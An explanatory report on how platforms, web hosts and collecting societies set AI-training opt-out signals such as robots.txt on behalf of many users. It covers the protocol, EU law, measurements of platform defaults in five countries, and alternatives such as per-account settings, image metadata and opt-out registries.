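# Intermediaries that state AI preferences on behalf of many people

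## What does it mean for an intermediary to state preferences about AI for many people?

An AI preference signal is a statement, usually machine-readable, of whether and how AI systems may use a piece of content. Companies that train AI models collect much of their data from the public web, and these signals are a common way to ask them to leave content out. The signal often comes from an intermediary rather than the author. Platforms, web hosts and collecting societies (organisations that license rights for their members) issue single signals on behalf of thousands or even millions of people, and these signals can differ from what those people want.

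Suppose that a photographer uploads a picture to a photo-sharing platform. She has a view on whether AI companies should train on it, but a crawler, the kind of program that fetches web pages automatically, has no way to ask her. It requests a file called robots.txt from the platform instead. The file might contain three lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler, and CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive many AI developers use as training data. The slash covers every address on the site, so the platform is asking both crawlers to stay away from her picture and everyone else's. The file doesn't record whether she would have been glad to see her work in a training set.

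### How a robots.txt file works

Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, devised the convention in 1994, and *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) made it a formal internet standard. Under the standard, a crawler downloads the file from the top level of the site and looks for its own name in the user-agent lines. One or more of these lines, together with the rules beneath them, form a group, and the crawler follows the group that names it. If no group does, it follows the group addressed to "*", which covers all remaining crawlers. If that group is missing too, no rules apply. The crawler then compares the address it is about to fetch with the allow and disallow lines in its group. The longest matching line applies, and if no line matches, the crawler may fetch the address.

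So GPTBot finds its name, matches the slash to the address of the photographer's picture, and doesn't fetch the picture. A new crawler that the platform doesn't know about finds neither its name nor a star, and may fetch the picture, because the file permits whatever it doesn't forbid. A platform that wants to refuse AI training while staying visible in search engines therefore has to know which crawlers to name. A missing file, like an empty one, permits everything. But if a server failure keeps a crawler from reading the file, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed, at least for a time.

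The format has fields for crawlers and addresses but not for people. A platform could get around this by giving each photographer a folder and writing a disallow line for each one who objects. But the standard only requires crawlers to read the first 500 kibibytes of a file. At thirty characters a line, that covers about 17,000 objectors, which is few for a large platform.

The rules also govern only fetching, so a disallow line stops CCBot whether the copy would have ended up in a language model or in a linguist's research. Some newer additions do specify how a copy may be used. For example, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, introduced a line in 2025 that can read "ai-train=no". However, the 2022 standard lets crawlers ignore lines it does not define.

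Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" its rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". To block crawlers that ignore the rules, a site needs passwords or network blocks. In *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment*, Hingle and Knodel (2025) trace this arrangement to a time when site owners mostly wanted search engines to visit and could rely on them to comply. AI training has weakened that shared interest, and a site owner has little chance of finding out who ignored the file. In *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) report that the inability to monitor compliance was participants' main complaint at a 2024 workshop on AI crawling held by the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's long-term design.

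### Who speaks, and what they do with people's wishes

The simplest intermediary is a website administrator who states AI preferences for the whole site in one file, on behalf of its staff, freelancers and commenters. Nottingham and Krishnan report that an administrator might not let the people who post on a site express their own preferences fully, or at all.

Platforms and hosts can reach much further because they also write signals for websites that other people run. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) defines delegated consent as a consent signal that an intermediary sets on behalf of its users. Platform and hosting defaults produced between 15% and 78% of the AI opt-outs on the five national webs Lawenda measured. The photographer's platform is also this kind of intermediary, although it sets its signal through a site-wide file.

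Institutional proxies, such as collecting societies, picture agencies and unions, state preferences under a written mandate, contract or law. How far that authority extends can still be unclear. This question bears on a German photographer's lawsuit over an AI training dataset, in which the Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

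Intermediaries of the same kind can differ in how well their signals reflect people's wishes, because some decide on people's behalf and others pass on what people have said. IdoSell, a Polish platform for online shops, keeps AI robots out until the merchant chooses to admit them, so the refusal is in place before the merchant has considered the matter. The website builder Squarespace also offers a setting against AI crawlers, but leaves it off unless the site's owner selects it, so a refusal on a Squarespace site is good evidence that the owner chose to refuse. IFPI, the recording industry's international body, also passes on people's choices, but by hand. Its *Reservations of Rights* is a list of links to declarations that holders of music rights have made themselves.

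An intermediary can also combine what people said, for instance by polling its members and adopting the majority's view. It then states that view on behalf of all its members, including those who voted against it.

The robots.txt file that a crawler reads does not record this history. The line "Disallow: /" is the same whether one engineer chose it or a million photographers voted for it, so a developer who sincerely wants to respect people's wishes cannot tell from the file how many of them were consulted.

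### Preferences, defaults and aggregation rules

A preference here is a ranking of options. For example, a photographer may prefer that her picture be left out of AI training, or that it be included. Preference intensity is how much she cares about the difference. Two photographers can both prefer to stay out, one because she fears for her livelihood and the other out of mild distaste, but a robots.txt file can't record that difference in intensity.

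A default is whatever applies to people who do nothing. Behavioural research has found that defaults strongly influence what people end up with, so Lawenda expected opt-outs that a platform sets by default to stay in place on most of its sites. An untouched default is hard to interpret because the person may agree with it, not care, or never have heard of the setting.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many individual preferences into one collective answer. The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Imagine 100 photographers on one platform. Sixty would slightly rather stay out of AI training, and each would pay €5 to do so. Forty want to be included because they hope AI systems will bring them clients, and each would pay €20. The platform would refuse under a majority vote, by sixty to forty. It would consent under a rule that adds up what each side would pay, because €800 is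 more than €300. Money is a crude measure of how much people care, though, since the rich can offer more. The platform would refuse again under a rule that lets any single objector block the use. It would need no aggregation rule if each picture could carry its own answer.

### Why anyone speaks for others

Intermediaries exist partly because dealing with each AI developer directly takes so much work. Nottingham and Krishnan describe publishers who have to consult each AI vendor to learn how to opt out of its training, and then keep watching for new vendors and changed policies. A newspaper can assign someone to do this, but a photographer with a day job can't. If a million photographers each dealt directly with fifty developers, there would be fifty million separate relationships. With a platform in between, each photographer and each developer needs only one.

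Crawlers need a way to check preferences that takes almost no time or computing power. A robots.txt file is one small download that a crawler can normally keep for up to a day, and checking an address against it means comparing a few characters. A registry that recognises each work by a digital fingerprint would be far more precise. The music business already uses such registries, but several workshop participants doubted that they would work across the whole internet. The European Commission has nonetheless been studying one for AI opt-outs, as it told the European Parliament in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026).

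The way developers build models also favours a plain yes or no over conditional permission. A finished general-purpose model draws on everything it learned at once, so the developer cannot apply a condition such as "non-commercial only" to one picture among billions. The developer has to drop the picture or train a separate model for each set of conditions. Even a platform that collected conditional answers from its users would have trouble finding a developer able to act on them.

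The remaining reason is bargaining power. A developer would not notice one photographer's refusal, but a platform or a collecting society can withhold a whole archive. The recitals of the European Union's main recent copyright law, *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), similarly say that authors and performers tend to be in the weaker contractual position, and mention collective bargaining as one way for them to secure appropriate pay. But that passage concerns contracts with publishers and producers, so it is weak evidence about opt-outs from AI training. A group also gains leverage only if it holds something that developers cannot easily replace, and at least one AI vendor at the 2024 workshop seemed unworried, remarking that "there are plenty of tokens available" even if many people opt out.

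### When a signal has legal force

In the European Union, a line in robots.txt can have legal force. Article 4 of the directive allows anyone, including companies, to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Article 4(3) withdraws this permission where rightholders have "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. This reservation is the legal form of the AI opt-out. It does not stop research organisations and cultural heritage institutions from mining works for scientific research, which Article 3 separately allows.

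Member states have worded the rule differently. Lawenda notes that Polish law requires a machine-readable format together with metadata, while the Slovak text does not require any particular form. Courts have also ruled differently. A Budapest appeal court accepted robots.txt as a valid machine-readable objection in a case about search indexing. In a case about a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, as the photographer's three-line file does.

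Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a copyright policy and, in particular, to "identify and comply with" these reservations (European Commission, *Article 53*, as of July 2026). Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the article's other duties, but not this one. *Recital 106* of the Act extends the duty to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained.

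The Act does not say which signals a provider must read, but signatories to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. For those companies, following robots.txt was a matter of courtesy and is now a commitment to a regulator. The European Commission says its AI Office supervises compliance with Article 53 for signatories and non-signatories alike, with enforcement powers from August 2026. The Commission was also working with rightholders and developers to agree on further protocols, but had published no list of them by October 2026.

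All of this depends on whether the mining exception covers training AI models, a question a Hungarian court put to the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google*. On 3 November 2026, the Court's adviser in the case called the training questions hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). If the judges agree that those questions are inadmissible, they can decide the case without answering them.

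Outside the EU, the same line in the file may have no legal force. Copyright law has no worldwide default for AI training (Keller, 2026, *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*), so the effect of a signal depends on where someone tries to rely on it.

Even inside the EU, Article 4(3) refers to reservations by rightholders, and Keller observes that website operators often do not hold the rights to what they publish. The photographer normally keeps the copyright in her picture and only licenses the platform to show it. If the article is read strictly, the platform's three lines might therefore reserve nothing, even for users who do object. A more generous reading would have them reserve rights for all users, including those who never wanted to refuse. Lawenda considers it legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's own decision.

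## Who sets the opt-outs that AI crawlers read?

In some countries, site owners write only a minority of AI opt-outs themselves, so the legal status of platform defaults matters. Lawenda measured five national webs in October 2026 and traced about three quarters of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs on his lists to a setting that one e-commerce platform had preselected for its customers.

Earlier studies counted opt-outs without separating those set by software companies from those written by site owners. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), for example, audited the domains behind three AI training datasets. According to Lawenda, it found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Opt-outs were therefore already common among the largest sources of training text, but these figures predate the platform settings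 that now produce many of them.

### Finding out who wrote a file

Lawenda crawled every domain that Common Crawl's archive contained for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and 3,445,751 sites responded. The archive contained between 13% (Germany) and 31% (Poland) of each country's registered domains. As a check, he drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry's public list of all 493,505 .sk names. The other four registries don't publish such lists.

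A site counted as opting out if, for instance, its robots.txt file blocked a named AI crawler from the whole site or contained the line "ai-train=no". Blocking all crawlers without mentioning AI did not count.

Lawenda's next step was to work out who had written each opt-out. Platforms generate robots.txt files from templates, which leave recognisable marks. On Shoptet, the e-commerce platform behind most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs, the file lists the standard addresses of a shop's cart and product filters. Files from IdoSell, the Polish shop platform, contain a comment about its recommendation system. These marks are unrelated to AI, so Lawenda could also use them to find shops that don't opt out, and calculate the share of each platform's shops that do.

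He then used help pages, archived files and the files themselves to establish how each platform's setting works. He called an opt-out a vendor default if it is there unless the owner changes it, and a vendor option if the owner has to switch it on. He classed files that fitted no template as shared files if they were byte-for-byte identical on at least two opted-out sites, and as individual files otherwise. The shared files probably come from plugins or copied lists.

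### How much depends on the default

Lawenda found opt-outs on only 45,837 sites, about 1.3% of those that responded. National rates ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Vendor defaults produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones. They produced between 15% and 20% in Poland, Hungary and Germany, where individual files were the most common source.

The share of a vendor's sites that opt out depends heavily on where the setting starts:

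| Vendor and country | Setting before the owner acts | Sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Poland | On | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Hungary | On | 67.0% |
| Shoptet, Slovakia | On | 62.4% |
| Shoptet, Czech Republic | On | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt, five countries | Off | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, five countries | Off | 0.19% |

Most owners probably keep their platform's default setting, which would explain the gap between 95% and 0.19%. Merchants chose their platforms rather than being assigned to them at random, so those on IdoSell may care more about AI training than those on Squarespace. But that difference seems unlikely to account for so large a gap.

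Cloudflare's low figure needs careful interpretation because the company can also block crawlers inside its own network, which doesn't show up in robots.txt. Cloudflare says more than one million customers had chosen its one-click block by July 2025. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that 17% of Cloudflare sites block AI training. That figure isn't comparable with Lawenda's, which covers five countries and only one of Cloudflare's tools, but it does suggest that Cloudflare's customers refuse more often than their robots.txt files show.

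### The Shoptet case

Shoptet gives each shop three settings, for search, AI answers and AI training. The owner can allow a use, disallow it or leave it unset. Unless the owner intervenes, the platform allows search, leaves AI answers unset and disallows training, which produces this line in the shop's robots.txt file:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

The line is new. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops' files and found that it had appeared in 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which fits a single software release. Within weeks, thousands of shops went from stating no AI preference to opting out, and their owners didn't have to do anything.

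About 382 of every 10,000 Czech sites on Lawenda's list opt out, and Shoptet's template accounts for 298 of those. Without the template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, assuming that no Shoptet merchant would have opted out in some other way. A few probably would have, so the true rates without the template would be a little higher.

Czech sites opt out of AI training at five times the rate of German sites. When Lawenda used a statistical model to account for each site's platform, the gap between the two countries shrank from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33, and Slovakia's gap with Germany shrank from 2.36 points to 0.38. Most of the Czech and Slovak gaps therefore reflect the market share of one company rather than national opinion or law. Poland's gap with Germany fell only from 1.50 points to 1.24, partly because Lawenda had built the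 list of Polish sites from more sources than the other lists.

About 60% of Shoptet's Czech shops carry the refusal, and about 1% carry a line that permits every use, presumably because the owner chose it. Almost two in five have no such line. Their owners may have cleared the setting, though that would be a lot of changes to a default only weeks old, or the new default may never have reached them. Lawenda's data fit both explanations. We also can't tell from the data how long merchants will keep the default, since he crawled the sites less than three months after the line first appeared.

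### Sites that drop out of the count

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler, CCBot, rarely enters its archive. A list of domains taken from that archive will therefore include too few of the sites that have refused, and a survey based on the list will underestimate how many refuse.

The random sample from the Slovak registry shows the size of this coverage error. Of the 7,787 sampled sites that answered, 4.30% opted out. The rate was 2.94% for sites on the Common Crawl list and 4.78% for sites missing from it. When Lawenda excluded every opt-out that named CCBot, the rates were 2.59% on the list and 2.03% off it, a difference that could be due to chance. A researcher using only the list would have put the Slovak rate at 2.94% instead of 4.30% and missed about a third of the opt-outs.

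The error also gives a distorted view of who sets the opt-outs. Vendor defaults account for 71% of opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30% in the registry sample, where individual files account for 47%. This is because Shoptet's line names no crawler, so its shops stay in the archive, while Cloudflare customers can switch on a file, described in *robots.txt setting*, that disallows CCBot across the whole site. Of the 47 sites in the sample that used this file, 46 were missing from the list.

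So the Czech figure of 78% is probably too high as well, though it is unclear by how much, because only Slovakia's registry allowed the comparison. Even 30% is a large share for signals that the law treats as individual decisions, but it supports a weaker claim than the lists do. Platform defaults are a major source of opt-outs on the Slovak web as a whole, but not the main one.

### Why popular sites refuse more often

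Lawenda also compared unranked sites with those on Tranco, a ranking of the web's most visited sites. Ranked sites make up about 1% of each national list and opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. The gap remains after adjustment for platform and country. Among the 131 German sites in Tranco's top 10,000, 31.3% opt out.

This doesn't show that small owners accept AI training, since an owner who has never heard of robots.txt publishes the same file as one who has thought about training and welcomes it. Others may object but consider the request pointless. Lawenda cites privacy research in which cynicism was a better explanation than lack of skill for people's failure to protect themselves. Some owners may dislike training but fear that any restriction will make them harder to find through AI search.

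The popular sites may also differ in ways that have little to do with how strongly their owners feel. Their text may be worth more to developers, and their owners have been more exposed to the public debate about AI. A large publisher can also assign staff to manage opt-outs. Lawenda measured neither the owners' resources nor their preferences, so the gap shows that people use the opt-out unevenly, but not why.

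### What a template can't reveal

Matching files to templates is a sensible way to trace a line's source, but an imperfect guide to who made the decision. The class of individual files is too broad, because 43% of them looked like the output of software in Lawenda's validation. When he ignored trivial differences such as blank lines and the site's own name, the share of all sites with a truly individual opt-out fell to between 0.23% and 0.44%, so few owners write their own.

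Identical text can still express a deliberate choice. The Czech internet industry association SPIR (2026) recommends a standard pair of lines for site operators who don't want their content used for AI training. A publisher who consults a lawyer and then pastes in those lines has made its own decision, even if its competitors' files are identical. So has a Shoptet merchant who read the default, agreed with it and left it alone. Lawenda's method groups that merchant with everyone who never opened the settings page.

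Some errors arise in identifying which platform a site uses. A merchant who replaces Shoptet's file altogether no longer counts as a Shoptet customer, which probably makes the default's effect look larger than it is. Customers of the German hosting company PixelX can be identified only by the file that contains its opt-out, so there is no way to tell how many have removed it.

A language model that had not seen Lawenda's results agreed with his classification on 299 of 300 sites. This suggests that he accurately identified which sites opt out, but it doesn't show whether their owners wanted to. Lawenda did not ask the owners, and he proposes surveys and interviews as the next step.

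### Protection, or a decision made for someone else

A default refusal may protect people who would object to training but will never find the setting. It may also commit people to a refusal they don't want. The same line can do either, depending on the shop owner, so it is useful to know how many owners are in each group.

Suppose that a platform has 1,000 merchants and that only 5% of those who dislike a default ever change it. If 700 merchants would rather refuse training, a default refusal misstates the wishes of 285 (the 300 who would allow training, minus the 15 who change the setting), while a default permission misstates the wishes of 665. If only 400 would rather refuse, the default refusal misstates the wishes of 570 merchants and the default permission those of 380. The better default therefore depends on what share of merchants would refuse training, and no platform appears to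 have published that figure.

Vendors have guessed instead, and their guesses conflict. Maho, a software package for online shops, opts shops out of AI training by default because, according to its *AI Crawlers & llms.txt*, training "gives the store nothing back". Shoptet's default has the same effect. But Lee's *Say it once* (2026), a Cloudflare announcement, suggests that an online shop "may want everything crawled and trained on" so that chatbots recommend its products. The website builder Springnest, whose customers include businesses that take bookings, allows training on every existing and new site unless the owner unticks a box, according to its *Choosing how AI tools may use your content*.

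These companies' defaults may differ because their customers want different things. But if their customers want much the same thing, at least one of the defaults misstates what most of them want. The companies also disagree about the facts. Springnest tells owners that refusing training doesn't affect whether they appear in AI answers today, while Lee assumes that a shop has something to gain from being in the training data. A merchant's preference might well depend on which of them is right.

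The best argument for refusing by default is that a mistaken refusal is easier to undo than a mistaken permission. A merchant who finds an unwanted refusal can delete it, and crawlers can collect the shop's pages on their next visit. Withdrawing a permission only affects future crawls, and companies may already have trained models on the text. This is a reason to be cautious when a platform knows nothing about its customers' views, but it isn't evidence that they object.

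People outside the platform can be worse off too. Lawenda points out that a few vendors' defaults can change how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text is available for training, and so perhaps how well models work in those languages. He also compares delegated consent with cookie notices, where a handful of companies supplied the consent screens for much of the web. Those screens often nudged people towards sharing data. Shoptet and IdoSell push away from sharing, but they have the same kind of power over what their customers appear to want.

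### Three ways to design the setting

Lawenda says platforms can set a default and tell owners about it, ask owners when they sign up, or set no default and leave owners to act.

Maho is an example of a disclosed default. In its documentation, it warns shop owners that upgrading to version 26.9 adds a refusal of AI training to their robots.txt file, lists each setting and explains how to remove it. This is better than a silent change, but the refusal still reaches every shop that does nothing, and some owners may not read the warning. Unless the platform records which owners saw it, an untouched setting is only slightly better evidence of agreement than it would be without the warning.

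A question at sign-up gives much better evidence of what people want, since a particular person gives each answer. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owner of each new domain whether to allow AI crawlers. However, the answers can depend on how the question is worded and presented. Lawenda cites field studies of cookie notices in which preselected answers and the position of the notice changed what people chose. A question at sign-up also misses everyone who joined before the platform introduced it.

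Cloudflare's settings show how easily an intermediary can switch from one design to another. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, would block training crawlers by default on pages with ads. The change would apply to all domains added from 15 September. They reasoned that an ad shows that the owner wants human visitors on that page. In August, Cloudflare replaced this plan with a box that new customers can tick to say that they earn money from ads. Ticking it sets AI training to "disallow", and customers who leave it empty start with no restriction.

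At sign-up, Cloudflare asks site owners about advertising and infers their view of AI training from the answer. The inference may often be right, since publishers that depend on advertising have good reason to worry about AI products that replace visits to their pages. It will be wrong for a blogger who runs ads but would be happy to have their posts used for training, and for a novelist without ads who would hate it. Both can change the setting, as with any other default.

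Cloudflare also had to deal with crawlers from Google, Apple and Microsoft that collect pages for both search and AI training. Lee and Becker's July plan would have blocked all three companies' crawlers on sites that refused training, so owners who refused would have risked their place in search results. Owners who allowed training might have done so only to protect their search traffic.

The version that Cloudflare released on 15 September, described in Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), separates the two decisions. As Rijo explains, owners can now choose among four settings for training:

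- "Allow" admits training crawlers unless another rule stops them.
- "Disallow AI Training" blocks crawlers that only collect training data, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and asks the three mixed crawlers through robots.txt not to use the pages for training.
- "Block on pages with ads" keeps all of these crawlers, including the mixed ones, off pages that carry advertising.
- "Block" keeps them off the entire site, which also cuts it off from those companies' search crawlers.

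For the mixed crawlers, the second setting still relies on each company to honour the request, and Microsoft doesn't plan to support it until early 2027. But a refusal under this system shows more clearly what a site owner wants on training than one under the July plan would have, because owners no longer have to weigh refusing against their search traffic.

By default, Cloudflare now copies new customers' dashboard settings into robots.txt. Refusals that studies like Lawenda's could not detect will start to appear there, so the number of opt-outs counted in future studies could rise sharply even if no site owner has changed their mind.

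A platform that sets no default in practice allows training for every owner who never acts, because crawlers may fetch whatever robots.txt does not forbid. On Squarespace, where the opt-out is initially off, this applies to 99.8% of sites. Lawenda's claim that having no default gives owners the most autonomy is therefore only partly convincing. Autonomy also depends on how hard it is to opt out. In *Feature request*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, a user complains that merchants cannot add a training refusal to the platform's robots.txt file without giving up the version that Shopify maintains for them. If that is right, a merchant who wants to refuse has to take over a technical file that most would rather leave alone.

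Asking people directly is the only one of the three designs that reliably produces evidence of what they want, provided the platform asks specifically about training and doesn't preselect an answer. Even then, the question reaches only the person who manages the site. That may be enough for a shop with one owner, but a platform that hosts other people's photographs, stories or comments would have to ask each contributor.

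## Can people on a platform state their own wishes?

Usually they can't, at least not in the file that crawlers read. Some of the best evidence comes from visual artists, who often have strong views on AI training and show their work on websites that other companies host. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 203 artists and then examined more than 1,100 artists' websites to see how much control the hosts gave the artists.

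### What artists wanted and what their hosts allowed

In the survey, 97% of the artists said they would like a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of those who hadn't heard of it said they were likely or very likely to use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. Of the 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had never used it there, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over the file.

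The researchers recruited artists through social circles and professional networks, such as Discord channels, and asked them to pass the survey on. This method tends to reach people who know each other and may think alike. More than half of the participants lived in North America, and 83% had done something to protect themselves against AI. Most of those used Glaze, a program that alters pictures to make them harder for AI models to imitate. One of the researchers, Shawn Shan, had helped create Glaze. The survey therefore probably overstates how many artists object to training. The finding about awareness is more reliable, because artists who worry less about AI have even less reason to know about robots.txt.

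For the second part of the study, Liu and colleagues took 1,182 websites from the member directories of two American associations, one for concept artists and one for animators. They opened accounts with the eight most common hosts to find out what users could change. The four hosts below show the range:

| Host | Control over AI crawlers in robots.txt | Artists' sites that refuse at least one |
|---|---|---|
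| Squarespace | A single on/off option | 17% |
| Wix (paid version) | The whole file | 0% |
| ArtStation | None | 0% |
| Carbonmade | None | 100% |

The other four hosts had no setting for AI crawlers either, and none of the artists' sites on them refused one.

On Squarespace, 49 of 293 artists (about 17%) had switched the option on. Lawenda found only 0.19% among Squarespace sites of all kinds, though his lists miss many sites that block Common Crawl. The artists' rate is also far below the 75% in the survey. Those two figures describe different groups of artists, and telling a researcher that you would use a tool takes no effort, so the gap doesn't measure how many people failed to act on their wishes. Liu and colleagues suspect that many artists didn't know about the option or didn't understand it. Squarespace told users that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", which a voluntary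 request can't guarantee, and it didn't list the crawlers the option covered. The paid version of Wix offered more control, but even the researchers struggled to work out how to edit the file.

ArtStation and Carbonmade each used one robots.txt file for all its artists. Artists on ArtStation couldn't add a refusal of AI training, and those on Carbonmade couldn't remove the lines that disallowed GPTBot and CCBot, even if they wanted their pictures in training data.

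### Why the choice stays with the site

Artists who join a platform accept its terms of service. Liu and colleagues found that none of the eight hosts claimed to own its users' work, but the terms differed on AI. Adobe and ArtStation said they did not use or license the work for generative AI training, while Wix's terms let it use the work to train its own AI tools to maintain and improve its services. Artists who dislike the terms can leave but usually can't negotiate them.

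The platform also writes the robots.txt file that outside developers' crawlers read. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on AI preferences. The group's draft *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) warns that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server.

A new signal makes robots.txt easier for site operators to use, but they still decide what the file says. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October 2026 that they would support a shared way to refuse AI training in robots.txt. An operator would write one group of rules for training instead of listing every company's crawler. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reproduces an example in which a site refuses training everywhere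 except in its press-kit folder. The proposal has no official status at the IETF, but Cooper thinks it could become the usual signal because of the companies that support it. The photographer from the first section would benefit only if her platform asked whether she allows training and put her answer in the file.

In *AI Preferences Signaling*, a draft submitted to the working group, Badii, Bailey and Levy (2025) argue that letting the owner of a large platform set AI preferences for what can be millions of creators centralises "a huge amount of control". They are especially concerned about people who want AI systems to use their work. They say a host's restrictive default often prevents creators and small site operators from sharing content for training or search. They give the example of a digital dictionary whose host blocks all AI systems, which keeps it out of language models that could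 help to preserve the language.

The draft contains no measurements, the dictionary is hypothetical, and Bailey works for the Internet Archive, which depends on being able to crawl the web. But some hosts, such as Carbonmade, do impose refusals that users can't remove, so a site-wide line can misrepresent people who welcome training as well as people who object to it. Among artists like those in the survey, though, a blanket refusal would misrepresent far fewer people than a blanket permission would.

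### A setting for each account

In March 2025, the social network Bluesky proposed letting each user state preferences about the reuse of their data. According to *Fediverse Report*, the proposal had four categories: generative AI, bulk datasets, public archiving and the bridging of posts to other networks. A user who objected to AI training would set "Generative AI" to "disallow" in the data reuse section of the app's settings. The setting would cover the whole account and apply in every app built on the same open system as Bluesky. For users who did nothing, the setting would be "undefined", and anyone collecting data would have to decide how to treat that.

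This requires very little of people, and it doesn't treat those who say nothing as having agreed or refused. But the preference belongs to the account, so if someone pasted a user's post into a forum, a crawler reading the forum would not find her signal. Even on Bluesky, developers could ignore it. The company wrote that the signal "does carry ethical weight, but is not legally enforceable", as quoted in *Bluesky proposes new privacy settings for its users* (2025).

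Some users were alarmed. BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training* reports that they saw the plan as reversing Bluesky's promise not to train AI on their posts, and one wrote, "Don't you cave now." A forum post titled *Bluesky To Sell Your Content To AI Data Miners* cited the proposal as evidence that Bluesky was planning content deals. Yet outsiders could already collect public posts, and the setting would have given these users a way to object. Platforms may conclude that it is safer not to ask their users about AI training.

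Users were still angry a year later, when *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI* (Tangermann, 2026) described a hostile response to the company's own AI product. But angry posts are a poor guide to what all users want, because people who don't mind have little reason to post. A setting that let users state their wishes would have produced better evidence, but Bluesky doesn't appear to have launched it. The developer ngerakines still called it a proposal in a 2026 post about possible improvements.

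Technical obstacles may also discourage platforms. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* points out that it is hard for a platform to tell a crawler that some users consent and others don't. With account settings, a developer has to look up each post's author and check that person's record, which takes far more work than reading one file for the whole site.

### A label inside each picture

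The photographer could instead put her answer in the image file's metadata, which can also hold details such as her name and the date. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, supports a field that states whether data mining is allowed. She would have to fill in this field for every picture before uploading it, perhaps in batches with editing software. She would also have to replace the files of any pictures already online.

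A label of this kind can stay in the file when someone reposts the picture, and a developer can still read it after separating the picture from its web page. But Nottingham and Krishnan report that websites commonly strip metadata to make files smaller and to protect privacy, since metadata can reveal more than people intend. The photographer's stated wish can therefore disappear on the first upload, even if no one decided to overrule her. Plain text can't carry such a label, so this method doesn't work for most posts and comments.

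The label also doesn't prove that the photographer made the choice. IPTC notes that an image's owner, distributor or publisher can add the label, so a picture agency could add it to its whole archive without asking the photographers.

Few sites seem to label individual pages or pictures. Liu and colleagues looked for "noai", a tag that the art platform DeviantArt introduced for web pages, and found it on only 17 of the 10,000 most visited sites. In IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey of about 500 news publishers, 38.1% blocked GPTBot in robots.txt, so general indifference doesn't explain the low use of labels. Editing one file is much less work than labelling thousands of pictures, and publishers can expect the large AI companies to read it. They can be less sure that those companies will read picture metadata. After a European Commission workshop in June 2026, CEPIC, which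 represents picture agencies, was still urging the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata as an effective opt-out.

### A registry of refusals

With a registry, the photographer doesn't need her platform's cooperation. Spawning, a company that makes opt-out tools, designed its Do Not Train registry to fit the way developers collect pictures. Many developers start from a dataset such as LAION-5B, which lists the web addresses and captions of billions of pictures, and then download the pictures directly from those addresses. The registry lets them check the addresses against a list of refusals just before downloading. As Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains, the downloading program usually doesn't read robots.txt at this stage.

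To use it, the photographer would search for her pictures in Have I Been Trained, Spawning's tool for exploring training datasets, and mark the ones she wanted to withhold. She could also use a browser extension, or register a whole domain if she owned one. Each entry covers one address, so she would have to find and register every copy on other sites and keep looking for new ones. Spawning said there was no effective way to register a refusal for every picture that looks exactly like hers.

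Early figures suggest that few people used the search tool to opt out their own work. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that about 40,000 works, or roughly one in 2,000, had entered the registry this way. More than 79 million came through partnerships with platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock. The figures don't show whether the platforms had asked their artists first, so a developer checking the registry could not assume that a refusal came from the person who made the picture.

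The registry later grew to more than 1.5 billion entries, and Stability AI said it would respect the opt-outs when training the third version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The registry's current state is less clear. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile in a catalogue of data-licensing projects, lists the public site as under maintenance and describes the system as in transition, although Spawning released an update to Have I Been Trained in September 2025. A refusal in a private registry lasts only as long as someone maintains the registry and developers check it.

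### Are finer choices worth the effort?

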